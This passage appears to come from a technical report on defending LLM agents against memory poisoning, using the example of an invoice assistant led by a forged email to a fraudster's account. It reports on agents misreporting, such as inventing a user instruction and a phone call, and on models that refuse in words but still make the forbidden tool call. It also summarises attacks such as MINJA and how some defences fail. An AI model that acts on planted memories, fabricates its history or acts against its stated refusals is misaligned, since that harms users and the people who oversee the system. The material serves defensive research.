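The chance of detecting drift is far lower if only one payment record among thousands has changed. The operator should therefore include questions about payment details and permissions in every round. Running each question several times would help distinguish drift from the model's normal variation in wording.

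The test can contaminate the memory it checks. If the operator asks "Did the user change her account on 3 March?" and the software saves the conversation, the question becomes another record about an account change. Running the test on a read-only copy avoids this.

When an answer changes, the operator needs to find out which record caused the change. In DriftGuard's example, an airline-booking agent retrieves a suspicious-looking decoy and an ordinary-looking record with a malicious payment address. Only neutralising the ordinary-looking record changes the harmful action. The straightforward version of this test removes one retrieved record at a time and reruns the task, so ten records require ten reruns.

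Removing one record at a time can miss duplicates, however. If two notes both name the fraudster's account, the assistant may still use it after losing either one, so each note will look harmless unless the operator removes both together. Even then, the test shows only that the notes determined the payment. A genuine instruction from the user would have the same effect, so the operator still has to check where the notes came from.

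## Rejecting, quarantining and correcting stored records

An operator who traces a misdirected invoice to the stored line about 3 March must then decide what to do with that line. Better software might have refused to store it, or quarantined it until someone had asked the user. If the line is false, deleting it won't be enough, because the assistant may already have used it to write a billing procedure and several summaries.

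### Checks at the point of writing

An admission check can examine the proposed text, any available information about its source, and the records already in the store. It can catch a known attack phrase, a command from a stranger or a contradiction. It can't observe how the agent will use the record months later, or distinguish a false statement from a true one if both have the same wording and source.

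An agent with many genuine memories has some protection even without a check on its records. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack on an assistant that looks up hospital records for clinicians and keeps one memory for all of them. The attacker tries to make the assistant return one patient's data when a clinician asks about another. When the memory started empty, this worked in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers first added six legitimate records to the memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

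The genuine records helped mainly by competing for the three retrieval slots. With ten slots, the attack worked in 38% and 27% of attempts. Doubling the poisoned messages from two to four made little difference. Sunil and colleagues expect a hospital with millions of records to be much harder to attack, but the difficulty probably depends on how many records concern the same patient. A new patient has few relevant records, as does a user changing banks for the first time. The researchers also tested only one pair of patient numbers, with a search that compares spelling instead of meaning. Their results suggest that tests on an empty memory exaggerate the danger, though a full memory may still be vulnerable.

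They then tried a defence in which a guard model and several fixed checks give each proposed memory a trust score from 0 to 1, and the software stores only those that score high enough. One check compares the agent's answer with the dataset's correct answer, which an operator wouldn't normally have. They sent 101 hostile queries through the system twice, each time using one model as both agent and guard.

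With GPT-4o-mini, the defence scored all 23 proposed memories at 0.4 or below and rejected them, including legitimate ones, so the memory was free of poison only because it was empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 proposed memories, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of them were poison.

Raising the threshold on such a score normally keeps out more poisoned memories but also rejects more genuine ones. In the Gemini run, raising it would have made no difference, because every rejected memory scored 0.4 or less and every accepted one scored 1.0. Any threshold in between admits the same 54 poisoned records. The defence also lowers scores as memories age, which makes a true record from last year look less trustworthy than a false one from yesterday.

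In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) divide the judgement into smaller questions. They used emails and calendar invitations to plant false memories in five memory systems, each run on four models. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the attacks, and the average activation rate was about 60%. A prompt-based detector caught 85% of attacks worded as commands but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests, a wider gap than Dash and colleagues found.

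Their defence, AM-Sentry, has three admission policies. In the loosest, a model simply decides whether a memory would be useful. In the middle one, it scores four properties from 0 to 1, and ordinary code combines them:

usefulness = 0.6 × future utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The software admits a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. Vulnerability is type × (1 − origin), where type is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a fact, and origin is 1 for the user, 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0 for an unknown source. The software therefore rejects an instruction in an untrusted email, because its vulnerability is 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8.

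But if the same email presents the new account as a fact, the type is 0, so the vulnerability is 0 whatever the source. Even with a trust score of 0, a fact that the model rates as essential has a usefulness of 0.6. The policy would admit that fact, so the policy is weak against false facts that could redirect a payment.

The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist and rejects any memory that appears capable of changing the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. A second model then checks for signs that the text manipulated the first. The policy admitted an average of 15% of the planted memories with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which applied the checklist poorly.

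AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them, removing those that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain orders or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. Together with the strictest policy, this screening reduced the success rate of the whole attack to below 12% on average, or 20% with Llama.

The defences made answers only slightly worse in a simulated working week that included changed deadlines and contact details. In the main results for the memory system A-Mem, the word-overlap score for answers usually fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the strictest policy or the screen. The score fell more with Llama because it blocked many legitimate memories. However, the attackers didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. The strictest policy could also reject a genuine instruction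 to change accounts, because it checks for potential harm before checking who sent the instruction.

### When to accept, reject or ask

How cautious a check should be depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that acting on a false record costs 100, ignoring a true one costs 10, and asking the user costs 2, in arbitrary units. If p is the probability that the record is true, the expected costs are:

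accept: 100 × (1 − p)

reject: 10 × p

ask: 2

The last line assumes that the user's answer settles whether to accept the record. Accepting then has a lower expected loss than asking when p is above 98%, and rejecting does when p is below 20%. In between, the assistant should hold the record and ask. If it couldn't ask, it should accept the record when p is above about 91%, where accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss.

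In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, one report of a new account gave a 17% probability that the change was real. Under this rule, the assistant wouldn't act on that report or ask the user about it. Three independent reports raised the probability to 77%, which is enough to justify asking the user. The assistant should never ask about the wording of a greeting, where either mistake might carry a loss of 1.

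The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 98% of the records rated at 98% are true. A model's own confidence may not be calibrated. Gemini gave a score of 1.0 to 54 hostile records, and this rule would have accepted them all without a question.

It also fails if the attacker can answer the question. Suppose a fraudster has access to the user's mailbox, and the assistant emails her to ask about the new account. He replies "yes", deletes the exchange, and the assistant records that the user has confirmed the change. Let b be the probability that an attacker confirms a false record in this way. The cost of asking becomes:

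ask: 2 + 100 × b × (1 − p)

At p = 50%, a 10% chance of interception raises the loss for asking from 2 to 7, while the loss for rejecting is 5. The range in which asking is worthwhile shrinks as b grows.

| Chance that the attacker answers | Hold and ask when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% and 98% |
| 10% | 60% and 97.8% |
| 50% | 86.7% and 96% |
| 78% or more | Never |

If the attacker always answers, asking provides no protection, and the loss is 2 higher than from accepting the record. The assistant should therefore ask through a channel the attacker is unlikely to control, such as a phone number the user gave when she set up the assistant. It must not take the number from a recent memory, because the same attacker may have planted that memory too.

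The question also needs to be specific. "Did you ask me to send invoices to the account ending in 42?" is much safer than a general request to approve pending updates. An outsider can exploit a casual yes, as Dash and colleagues show with attacks that depend on a likely reply. An attacker can also plant dozens of doubtful records to generate questions. Fifty questions would cost 100 in this example, as much as one misdirected payment.

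### Quarantine and signed status changes

While the assistant waits for an answer, the record should be in quarantine, where people can inspect it but it can't affect answers or actions. The software has to exclude it from ordinary retrieval, consolidation, and any count of supporting records. Consolidation is easy to overlook, but a summary written during the wait could put the claim back into normal memory in different words.

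Quarantine limits the damage while someone investigates, but it doesn't detect anything itself. If the record is true, quarantining it means invoices must either wait or go out with the old account.

Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, suggests a way to record how suspicion of a memory changes. The software can label a memory "unverified", "poison_suspect", "poison_likely", "poison_confirmed" or "poison_refuted". The last label clears the memory, because it means that later evidence refuted the suspicion. Only one system identity, the housekeeper, may change a label, and it signs each change with a private key. In simplified form, the software computes this for change number n:

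hash(n) = H(memory ID, label, confidence, hash of the text, signed event, hash(n − 1))

When a detector labels a memory, the signed event records the detector's version and the signals that led to the label. Each cryptographic hash depends on the previous one, so nobody can remove an earlier suspicion from the history without detection. Changing the memory's text also makes verification fail. A database administrator can still overwrite the data, but an outside verifier with trusted copies of the public keys can detect the change.

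As with any signature, these establish who changed a label, not whether the label is right, and a stolen key defeats them.

Saidi tested the labels on 100 factual questions, each with five hostile passages from PoisonedRAG, a benchmark of planted text. All 500 passages entered the memory, stayed there and were eventually labelled "poison_likely". None appeared in the top five search results for the question it targeted. In a follow-up experiment, Saidi compared searches that used the labels with searches that ignored them.

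| | Attacked questions with poison in the top five | Correct answers without poison | Correct answers with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels ignored | 94 of 100 | 71% | 40% |
| Labels used | 0 of 100 | 68% | 65% |

The labels clearly helped, and the small drop in accuracy without poison could be chance. But Saidi had calibrated the detector on the same 100 questions. It looks for several passages in one session that begin with the same unusual, question-like wording. The first passage in each group of five looked harmless on arrival and received its label only after others had followed. A lone passage stays "unverified", so the detector would probably miss an invoice fraud that needed only one email. The signing scheme could work with a better detector.

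"Quarantine" has a weaker meaning in MutMem. If a new memory contains a known warning marker, the software keeps it active but gives it the lowest retrieval weight, 0.1 on a scale that runs to 3, which makes retrieval less likely but still possible.

MutMem also reduces a memory's weight after each bad outcome, by at most 18% at the default setting. A memory that starts with a weight of 1 would need twelve bad outcomes in a row to reach the minimum. That is far too slow for bank details, though it may be reasonable for restaurant recommendations.

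### MemLineage: restricting actions instead of memories

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, let the agent keep reading doubtful memories but restrict what it can do because of them. Each memory has its writer's signature and a risk level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). It also has a list of parents, the memories in context when the agent wrote it, with a weight for how much each one influenced the text. The software calculates the risk level of a new memory as follows:

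risk(new) = the highest risk among parents whose influence is above τ

The operator chooses the threshold τ, a number between 0 and 1. If the assistant summarises a stranger's email together with the user's messages, the summary inherits the email's risk level of 3, and so does any later summary made from it. This resembles He and Yu's rule against promotion, but the agent can still use the summary to answer harmless questions.

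When the agent attempts a sensitive action such as a payment, a gate checks the memories the action relies on. The gate can block the action, prompt the user, or remove the untrusted text and have the agent try again. If a trusted source supplies a different value, the gate can use that value instead. For the invoice assistant, it could replace the fraudster's account with the one in a protected field and let the invoice go out.

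Signatures alone stopped only one of the three attacks that Ouyang and Hou modelled. In the other two, the poisoned memory had a valid signature because the agent had written it. The full system stopped all three. The tests were scripted and had fixed outcomes, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but not how often it would work in practice.

Smaller tests used real models. Without the defence, an agent using GPT-5.3 Codex took the forbidden action in 25% of 20 trials. With it, the agent never did, although 20 trials can't rule out a true rate of up to about 16%. In six banking tests with a deliberately gullible agent, the defence reduced successful attacks from six to none. The agent completed the user's own task in two of the six tests when the gate could only refuse, and in four when it could substitute trusted values.

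The weak point is the list of parents. If the software fails to list the email, or rates its influence at or below τ, the new memory can count as trusted. Suppose τ is 0.3 and the software rates the influence of the original at 0.9 in the first rewriting, with each later link 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link then has a strength of:

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

This is below the threshold, so the fifth summary loses its link to the email and becomes trusted. A strict mode closes one of these gaps by refusing sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parents, but it also blocks a genuine instruction that the user saved directly, unless she confirms it again.

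MutMem and MemLineage address different parts of the problem.

| | MutMem | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for suspicion | A detector recognises a pattern | The memory has an untrusted ancestor |
| Effect | Search treats the memory as untrusted | The agent can read it but not use it to justify a sensitive action |
| A summary written from the memory | Is a new record with its own label | Inherits the risk level if the link is strong enough |
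| Likely failure | An unfamiliar attack, or a single planted record | A missing or weak link |

For payment details, MemLineage's approach is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the email as an attack. An operator could also use MutMem, which is better at preserving the history of a judgement that may later turn out to be wrong.

### What the false-positive results show

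Saidi reports that only 4 of 18,808 legitimate memories, or about 0.02%, were labelled "poison_likely" at the end of the test. But the detector had been adjusted to the test material, and the legitimate memories were background passages for factual questions. They didn't include a user changing her bank account, which is the sort of genuine record most likely to look like an attack. The test also shows little about release, since all four memories kept the label.

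A separate quality check in MutMem rejected 1,120 of 20,000 attempts to save legitimate text (5.6%) and none of the 500 attempts to save poison. Saidi doesn't count the rejected legitimate attempts as false alarms because the check wasn't designed to detect poison, and some of the text may not have been worth saving. But a user would lose a useful memory whichever check rejected it.

MemLineage raised no false alarms in four scripted workflows. Even if those had been a random sample of real work, that result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 53% at the 95% confidence level. Torres and colleagues' simulated week is a better test because it included legitimate changes, but they report the overall loss of usefulness, not how many genuine memories the defence rejected.

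Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter because planted records are likely to be rare. Suppose a store contains 10,000 records, 10 of which are planted, and a detector catches all 10. With a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, it also flags about 2 genuine records. At 5%, it flags about 500, so 98% of its alarms are false.

If each question counted as a loss of 2, asking about every record the second detector flagged would mean 510 questions and a total loss of 1,020, more than the loss of 1,000 from acting on all 10 false records. It therefore makes sense to reserve questions for records that could cause serious harm.

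### Deleting or keeping a refuted record

Once the user has denied giving the instruction, the operator could delete or keep the false record. Saidi argues for keeping it, because deletion destroys evidence an investigator would need and makes a mistaken judgement harder to reverse. In the MutMem test, the software could label the first passage in each group only because it had kept that passage until the others arrived. Keeping a forged record can also help identify the next attempt by the same sender.

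The main objection to keeping suspect records is privacy. A suspect email may contain a customer's bank details, and a genuine memory flagged by mistake may contain the user's own. MutMem doesn't let anyone delete individual memories, only destroy the entire database. European data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, so an operator using MutMem could have to erase all of the assistant's memories to honour one request.

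Deleting an entry in MemLineage adds a signed note, called a tombstone, containing the entry's identity and the reason for its removal. The original line stays in the log but contains only a hash, so an operator could in principle erase the text and keep proof that the record existed.

The other danger is that the false record will come back into use, because the labels protect the store only if every program that reads it checks them. When Saidi's software ignored the labels, poisoned records reached the top five results for 94 of 100 questions. A new search tool that ignored the labels, or an export to another agent that left them out, could have the same effect.

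A sensible compromise is to move the full text to an archive that no agent searches, set a date for deleting it, and leave a short note in ordinary memory: "An email of 3 March claimed that the user had changed accounts. She denied it on 9 May." The note should leave out the fraudster's account number, so that a careless summary can't list it as the user's payment details.

### Retracting what the assistant derived

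By the time the user denies the instruction in May, the assistant has relied on it for two months. Computer scientists studied a similar problem long before language models. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each belief and withdraws beliefs that lose their support. A reason, called a justification, is a set of other beliefs. In a simplified version, the rule is:

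the program holds belief B if it holds every belief in at least one justification for B

The program accepts some starting assumptions without justification. When it withdraws one, it rechecks every belief that depended on it and removes only those with no remaining justification.

Doyle's system excludes circular support, so the chain of support must lead back to a starting assumption. Otherwise, the assistant could believe that the user wants the new account because it has been using that account, and that it should use the account because she wants it. The two beliefs would support each other even after the program had withdrawn the email they were originally based on.

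In 1986, Johan de Kleer published a truth maintenance system that stores each combination of assumptions sufficient for a belief. Suppose either an email or a phone call is enough to support the belief that the user has changed accounts. If the email turns out to be forged, the program removes the combination that contains it and keeps the belief because the call still supports it.

Under MemLineage's rule, a memory derived from both the email and the call gets the higher of their two risk levels, so the email would make this belief untrusted even though the call alone would have been enough to support it. This is a reasonable precaution before a payment, but the older approach is better for repair because it preserves beliefs that still have good support.

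The next table shows how a repair might work after the user denies the instruction.

| Record | Source | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Email of 3 March about a new account | Fraudster | Move to the archive |
| "The user told me to use the new account" | The email | Withdraw |
| Billing procedure with the new account | The withdrawn note | Restore the previous version |
| Log entry for an April invoice naming the new account | Invoicing software | Keep |
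| April summary with the new account and the user's holiday dates | The withdrawn note and a message from the user | Rewrite from the user's message |

The log entry has to stay because the invoice went out with the wrong account, and the assistant needs that record to warn the customer.

This is harder with current agents than it was for Doyle, whose program received a justification with each belief. A language model leaves no reliable record of which lines it used for a summary. As with the rule against promotion, the system will reject sound notes if it lists too many sources for them and keep false notes if it lists too few.

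It is safer to suspend everything that might depend on the forged email and rewrite it from the remaining originals. The operator can then search every store for the fraudster's account number to find copies that the links missed. That search won't find a rule such as "no need to confirm changes by phone", which may have come from the same email. MemLineage substitutes trusted values, which corrects the payment but leaves the memories behind it unchanged, and Saidi didn't test repairing summaries.

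Rollback is simpler because the operator restores the whole store from a copy made before 3 March and doesn't need to know which records depend on which. But this also removes every genuine memory saved since then. At 20 new records a day, rolling back a forgery discovered after 60 days would delete 1,200 records. The software could reprocess the saved conversations without the email, but the model might produce different records the second time.

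Rollback is still the better choice if the attacker could edit the files directly, as in Cisco's demonstration on Claude Code, because the links between records may be false too. The operator needs a copy that the attacker couldn't reach. It should predate the attack, which may have started earlier than the first false record anyone noticed.

### Several identity stores with one writer

An operator might try to detect tampering by keeping the agent's identity in several stores and comparing them, since a corrupted store should be inconsistent with the others. Menon proposes six stores, adding procedures, markers of importance, relationships and a summary of core values to the usual identity and memory files. Menon has implemented only the identity and memory files and hasn't tested how independent the stores would be.

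Independence depends on who writes to them. Suppose that a false claim has a 10% chance of getting past any one writer. If three independent writers maintain a store each, the chance that it gets into at least two of them is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three stores each have an independent 10% chance of accepting a false claim, the chance that at least two accept it is 2.8%. If the same model writes to all three, the chance remains 10%, because a false claim it accepts once can enter every store, and the matching records will then be false corroboration.

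Menon also suggests asking the agent a standard set of questions, hashing the answers, and counting how many bits differ from an earlier hash. This would need a hash that gives similar codes to similar answers, unlike an ordinary cryptographic hash, in which changing one letter alters about half the bits. Questions about the agent's values also wouldn't reveal a false bank account, since an assistant can remain honest, helpful and polite while sending invoices with the wrong details.

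For the invoice assistant, three records with different writers would be more useful than six files written by the same model. The three records would be an account field that only the user can change, a log kept by the invoicing software, and the assistant's own memory. If the memory contains the new account and the protected field contains the old one, the assistant has a reason to stop and ask. After an attack, the operator must also correct every store, because a single uncorrected copy could put the false account back into the others at the next consolidation.

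## Expressing doubt in an answer

Suppose the operator has corrected every store, and ordinary memory holds only the short note about the email of 3 March and the user's denial. In June the user asks what happened. The assistant drafts this reply: "On 3 March you told me to use a new account, and you confirmed it by phone. The April invoice named that account. Invoices now go to the old one."

The first sentence contains two errors, although the store contains neither of them. The model has turned a stranger's claim into something the user said, and it has invented a phone call because instructions like this often come with one. He and Yu express the underlying problem in *Stored Is Not Supported* as another non-implication:

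the model can generate a claim ⇏ the agent's accepted records contain it

Both errors arise while the model is writing, so cleaning the store or limiting the model's input doesn't prevent them. He and Yu therefore add a check on the draft before it reaches the user.

### Generate, verify and revise

The check works on each claim in the draft separately.

1. **Generate.** The model writes a draft from the records that the person asking is allowed to see. A program called the mediator holds the draft back.
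2. **Extract.** The mediator finds every claim about the agent, the user or their named relationships, and turns each into a structured query with a subject, an event and a time. It separates claims about the past from statements about the records, such as "I have no record of that." General knowledge, such as how bank transfers work, is outside its scope.
3. **Resolve.** The mediator looks up the evidence for each claim and gives it one of the three labels described earlier (supported, unknown or unavailable), plus any flags for conflict, staleness or withholding.
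4. **Release, qualify or replace.** A claim that passes goes out. One that needs a qualification must carry it. The mediator blocks anything else, or puts an approved statement about the records in its place.
5. **Revise.** If the mediator blocks a claim, it can ask the model for a new draft, which goes back to step 2. The model learns only as much about the reason as the recipient may know.

A claim about the past must meet five conditions:

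release = exact match ∧ supported ∧ properly qualified ∧ disclosure allowed ∧ records still current

(∧ means "and".) Because the match must be exact, a record that the user *asked about* a new account can't support the claim that she *asked for* one. The last condition matters if she corrects a record while the model is writing. The mediator must then check the draft against the new version or, if the policy permits, add a phrase such as "as of our last session".

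If two incompatible records each have enough evidence, both get the label "supported", and only the conflict flag stops the assistant from stating one of them as fact.

The invoicing log and the protected account field support the June draft's statements about the April invoice and the current account, so those statements pass. The statements about the instruction and the phone call don't pass. A revised reply could be: "An outside email of 3 March claimed that you had changed accounts. I have no record that you gave that instruction. The April invoice named the new account. Invoices now go to the old one."

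### The 24 hand-written cases

He and Yu tested the resolving and releasing steps on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19, releasing the claim without qualification would be unsafe. The claim might come from a web page with hidden instructions or from a chain of summaries that all derive from one conversation. These cases might also involve an expired permission or a preference that the user has since corrected. The other five are controls, in which the claim has proper support and should be released. The researchers compared their check with two simpler rules.

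| Release rule | Unsafe claims released unqualified | Supported claims released |
|---|---|---|
| Assert anything retrieved or generated | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check the source label only | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Full check | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

The full check blocked 17 of the 19 unsafe claims and replaced the other two with a statement that the records disagree. The source label alone caught one, because it doesn't show whether two records share an origin, whether a permission has expired or whether a newer record has replaced an old one.

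These results show that the program follows its own rules. He and Yu wrote both the rules and the expected outcomes, and they didn't test any language model or retrieval system end to end. The claims were already in structured form, so the tests skipped the hardest step, which is extracting claims from text. A sentence like "Since you changed accounts, your customers have paid faster" implies a change without stating it directly, and an extractor could easily miss it. If a model drafted 200 unsupported claims in a year and the extractor caught 95% of them, ten would still reach the user.

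The controls are also fairly easy. All five claims had at least two independent sources, but much of what an assistant stores about its user is something the user said only once. An operator who required two sources for everything would block most of it, and the test doesn't measure how often that would happen. He and Yu acknowledge that the design would fail if it blocked too many good answers, if extraction missed too many claims, or if a simpler rule worked as well with less delay.

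### Wording for four kinds of record

In every row but the last, the user asks, "Did I tell you on 3 March to send invoices to a new account?" In the last row, a customer asks whether she gave that instruction. The right reply depends on what is wrong with the record.

| Record | Reply | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | "I have no record of that. I don't have records of our phone calls, so you may have told me in one. Do you want to change the account?" | Keeps using the old account |
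| Disputed | "My records disagree. A note says you did, but I can trace it only to an outside email, and on 9 May you told me you hadn't. I'm treating the note as unconfirmed." | Keeps using the old account and the note in quarantine |
| Expired | "Yes, for invoices up to 30 June. That period has ended, so I'm using the old account again. Do you want to extend it?" | Returns to the old account |
| Restricted | "I don't discuss instructions about her accounts, whether or not there are any. To check payment details, please call her on a number you already have." | Tells the customer nothing about the record |

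"I'm not sure" would be a poor substitute for any of these, because the user couldn't tell from it whether to supply missing information, settle a contradiction or renew an instruction.

The reply about the disputed record gives the source of each conflicting account instead of combining them into "you probably did". In the expired case, the answer to her question is still yes, because the instruction's expiry doesn't change what she said in March.

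### When "I can't tell you" reveals the answer

Suppose the assistant tells customers "I have no record of that" when there is no instruction about a new account, and "I can't tell you that" when there is one. Any customer who notices the pattern can learn from the refusal that the instruction exists. As He and Yu prove, the same is true of any assistant that always replies differently in the two cases, provided the person asking knows its policy.

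The leak can be large even if the pattern isn't perfect. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that the user has changed banks, which is odds of 1 to 9. The assistant refuses to answer every time a restricted record exists, but also refuses in 5% of cases where there is none. After a refusal, the odds are:

(1/9) × (1/0.05) = 20/9 ≈ 2.22

That is a probability of about 69%. If the assistant gives the same reply in both cases, the probability stays at 10%.

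This is why He and Yu let a policy prescribe the same reply in both cases. That reply should also be true in each case. Saying "I have no record of that" to hide a restricted record would be a lie, but "I don't discuss her accounts, whether or not there is anything to discuss" is true either way.

The assistant also has to use this reply from the beginning. If it tells a customer in January that the user hasn't changed banks and in March that it can't discuss the matter, the customer can guess that the user changed banks in between. A longer delay before refusing could give the same hint, and He and Yu's proof doesn't cover such side channels.

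Secrecy can harm a customer who asks about a new account, because he may be trying to avoid paying a fraudster. Directing him to a phone number he already has lets him check without the assistant revealing anything.

### Confidence when sources conflict

A model can state how confident it is and hedge when the number is low, but this works only if the number drops when the evidence gets worse. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six open models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. The models received neither page, one of them, or both in either order.

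The next table gives averages over the six models. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

| Pages provided | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 0.456 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.084 |
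| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 0.168 |

Adding the incorrect page to the correct one lowered average confidence by only 5 or 6 percentage points, depending on the order, while accuracy fell by 9 or 20 points. Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. An assistant with two conflicting notes about an account might therefore answer differently depending on which note its search returned first.

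The worst case for the invoice assistant is seeing only the false record, because there is then no sign of a conflict. When Han and colleagues let the models skip the questions they were least confident about, accuracy on the rest was slightly lower than on the full set. A separate program that estimated the risk of a confident error did much better. When the models answered only a quarter of the questions, combining its estimate with their confidence raised accuracy by 33 points over using confidence alone. But the researchers had trained that program separately for each arrangement of pages. A version trained on other arrangements was worse at recognising errors than the models' own confidence, and in real use the arrangement is unknown.

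Han and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that the models gave to "yes" and "no". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, instead asked four small open models to state their confidence as a percentage. When the models answered using passages from an ordinary search, their average calibration error was above 0.4. In a controlled test on two of the models, adding two contradictory passages to a correct one left stated confidence about the same, but it predicted accuracy much less well. Adding irrelevant passages raised stated confidence.

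Training on about 2,000 examples improved calibration, but one of the rules behind the examples doesn't suit an agent's memory. Under that rule, the model falls back on what it learned in training when retrieved passages contradict each other. That may work for questions about geography, but a model's training contains nothing about what a particular user said on 3 March, so the rule would encourage the assistant to guess.

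Asking "Are you sure?" does not replace checking the evidence. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow their memories too readily, the question reinforced answers based on misleading or outdated memories. On tasks that depend on personal memories, scores fell by 22% to 46% in every set-up. It is better to ask which record the answer comes from.

Most of these models are small, and the newest commercial models may be better calibrated. Health and general-knowledge questions also differ from questions about an agent's past. Until someone tests calibration on the latter, it is safer to base an answer's wording on the flags attached to the records than on a confidence percentage from the model.

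### How people react to doubt

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants difficult trivia questions with the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied less on hedged answers, though they were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than the same hedge in English. They relied most on plain answers with no expression of confidence, even more than on emphatic ones. Reporting a doubtful record plainly, as in "Invoices go to the new account", is therefore likely to encourage people to rely on it.

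People also dislike not getting an answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people in the United States rate 18 answers each. Some answers were correct, some were false, and in most groups two or four were refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate.

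Giving a reason for refusals helped when they were rare. When two of the system's 18 answers were refusals, adding that it had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Refusing some questions didn't make people think the system's other answers were more accurate.

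These were general questions with nothing at stake, and a user whose customers have paid a thief might value a refusal more. But a developer who trains an assistant on such ratings would reward it more for inventing a memory than for admitting that it has none. The results also favour expressing doubt only about claims that matter and always giving the reason.

How the assistant displays doubt can have unintended effects. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the relations between pieces of information led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. Citations can also increase trust when the source is weak, according to earlier research summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*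 (2026). "Source: email, 3 March" might therefore reassure the user, so the assistant could state the problem with the source, as in "an email from an address I can't verify".

### Doubting the account and using it anyway

The assistant could write "I'm not certain this account is right" and still send the invoice with that account on it. Stating a doubt doesn't automatically change the action. The invoicing tool takes a customer, an amount and an account number, and has no field for uncertainty. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with search tools, which receive the agent's query but not its doubts about whether the query is right.

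Researchers have measured a similar gap with harmful requests. *Mind the GAP* (2026) defines it as a model refusing in words but making the forbidden tool call. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, models with tools carried out up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. Both studies show that an operator can't infer what an agent will do from what it writes, although they tested refusals of harmful requests rather than doubts about a memory.

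Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models act on their doubts when errors become more expensive. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. With confidence c, answering is worthwhile only if:

c − λ(1 − c) ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

A model should answer if it is at least 50% confident when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and at least 99% confident when the penalty is 100. The researchers told the models the penalty, but the models almost never abstained, however high it was. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

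When software applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence, all ten models did better on a set of very hard questions. With high penalties, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Every model still scored below zero, the score it would have earned by always abstaining. The rule could not correct for confident wrong answers. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test used exam questions, not payments.

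There is evidence that a model's confidence influences its decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict whether each of four models would abstain, even after accounting for confidence calculated from answer probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted whether the answer was right. These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because confidence may affect which questions a model declines without making it decline more of them when the stakes rise.

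For payments, the software should therefore enforce the restraint. The flags used to qualify a sentence can also block a tool call, so that a disputed or expired record can't supply the account number on an invoice. He and Yu's guarantee doesn't cover tool calls that bypass the mediator, so the operator has to check those too.

The assistant then needs to resolve its doubt. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about what the user wants, which calls for asking her, from uncertainty about facts elsewhere, which calls for a search or another check. A change of account can involve both kinds of uncertainty.

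In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate controller to decide whether an agent should ask the user, search, take a reversible action or take an irreversible one. To get training data, they copied the state of a simulated task at 1,036 decision points, tried every permitted kind of action from each and recorded the results. The controller scores each option by its predicted chance of success, minus penalties for the burden of the interaction and the risk of an unauthorised irreversible action. It raised a small agent's overall score by up to 0.0575.

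If the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, it returns control to the agent for the rest of the task. This improved results in the simulation, where too much intervention did harm, but it would be dangerous in an invoicing system. If the controller kept proposing to ask the user about her account, it would return control on the third proposal, and the agent could then send the invoice without an answer. A block on unconfirmed accounts should stay in place however many times the assistant triggers it.

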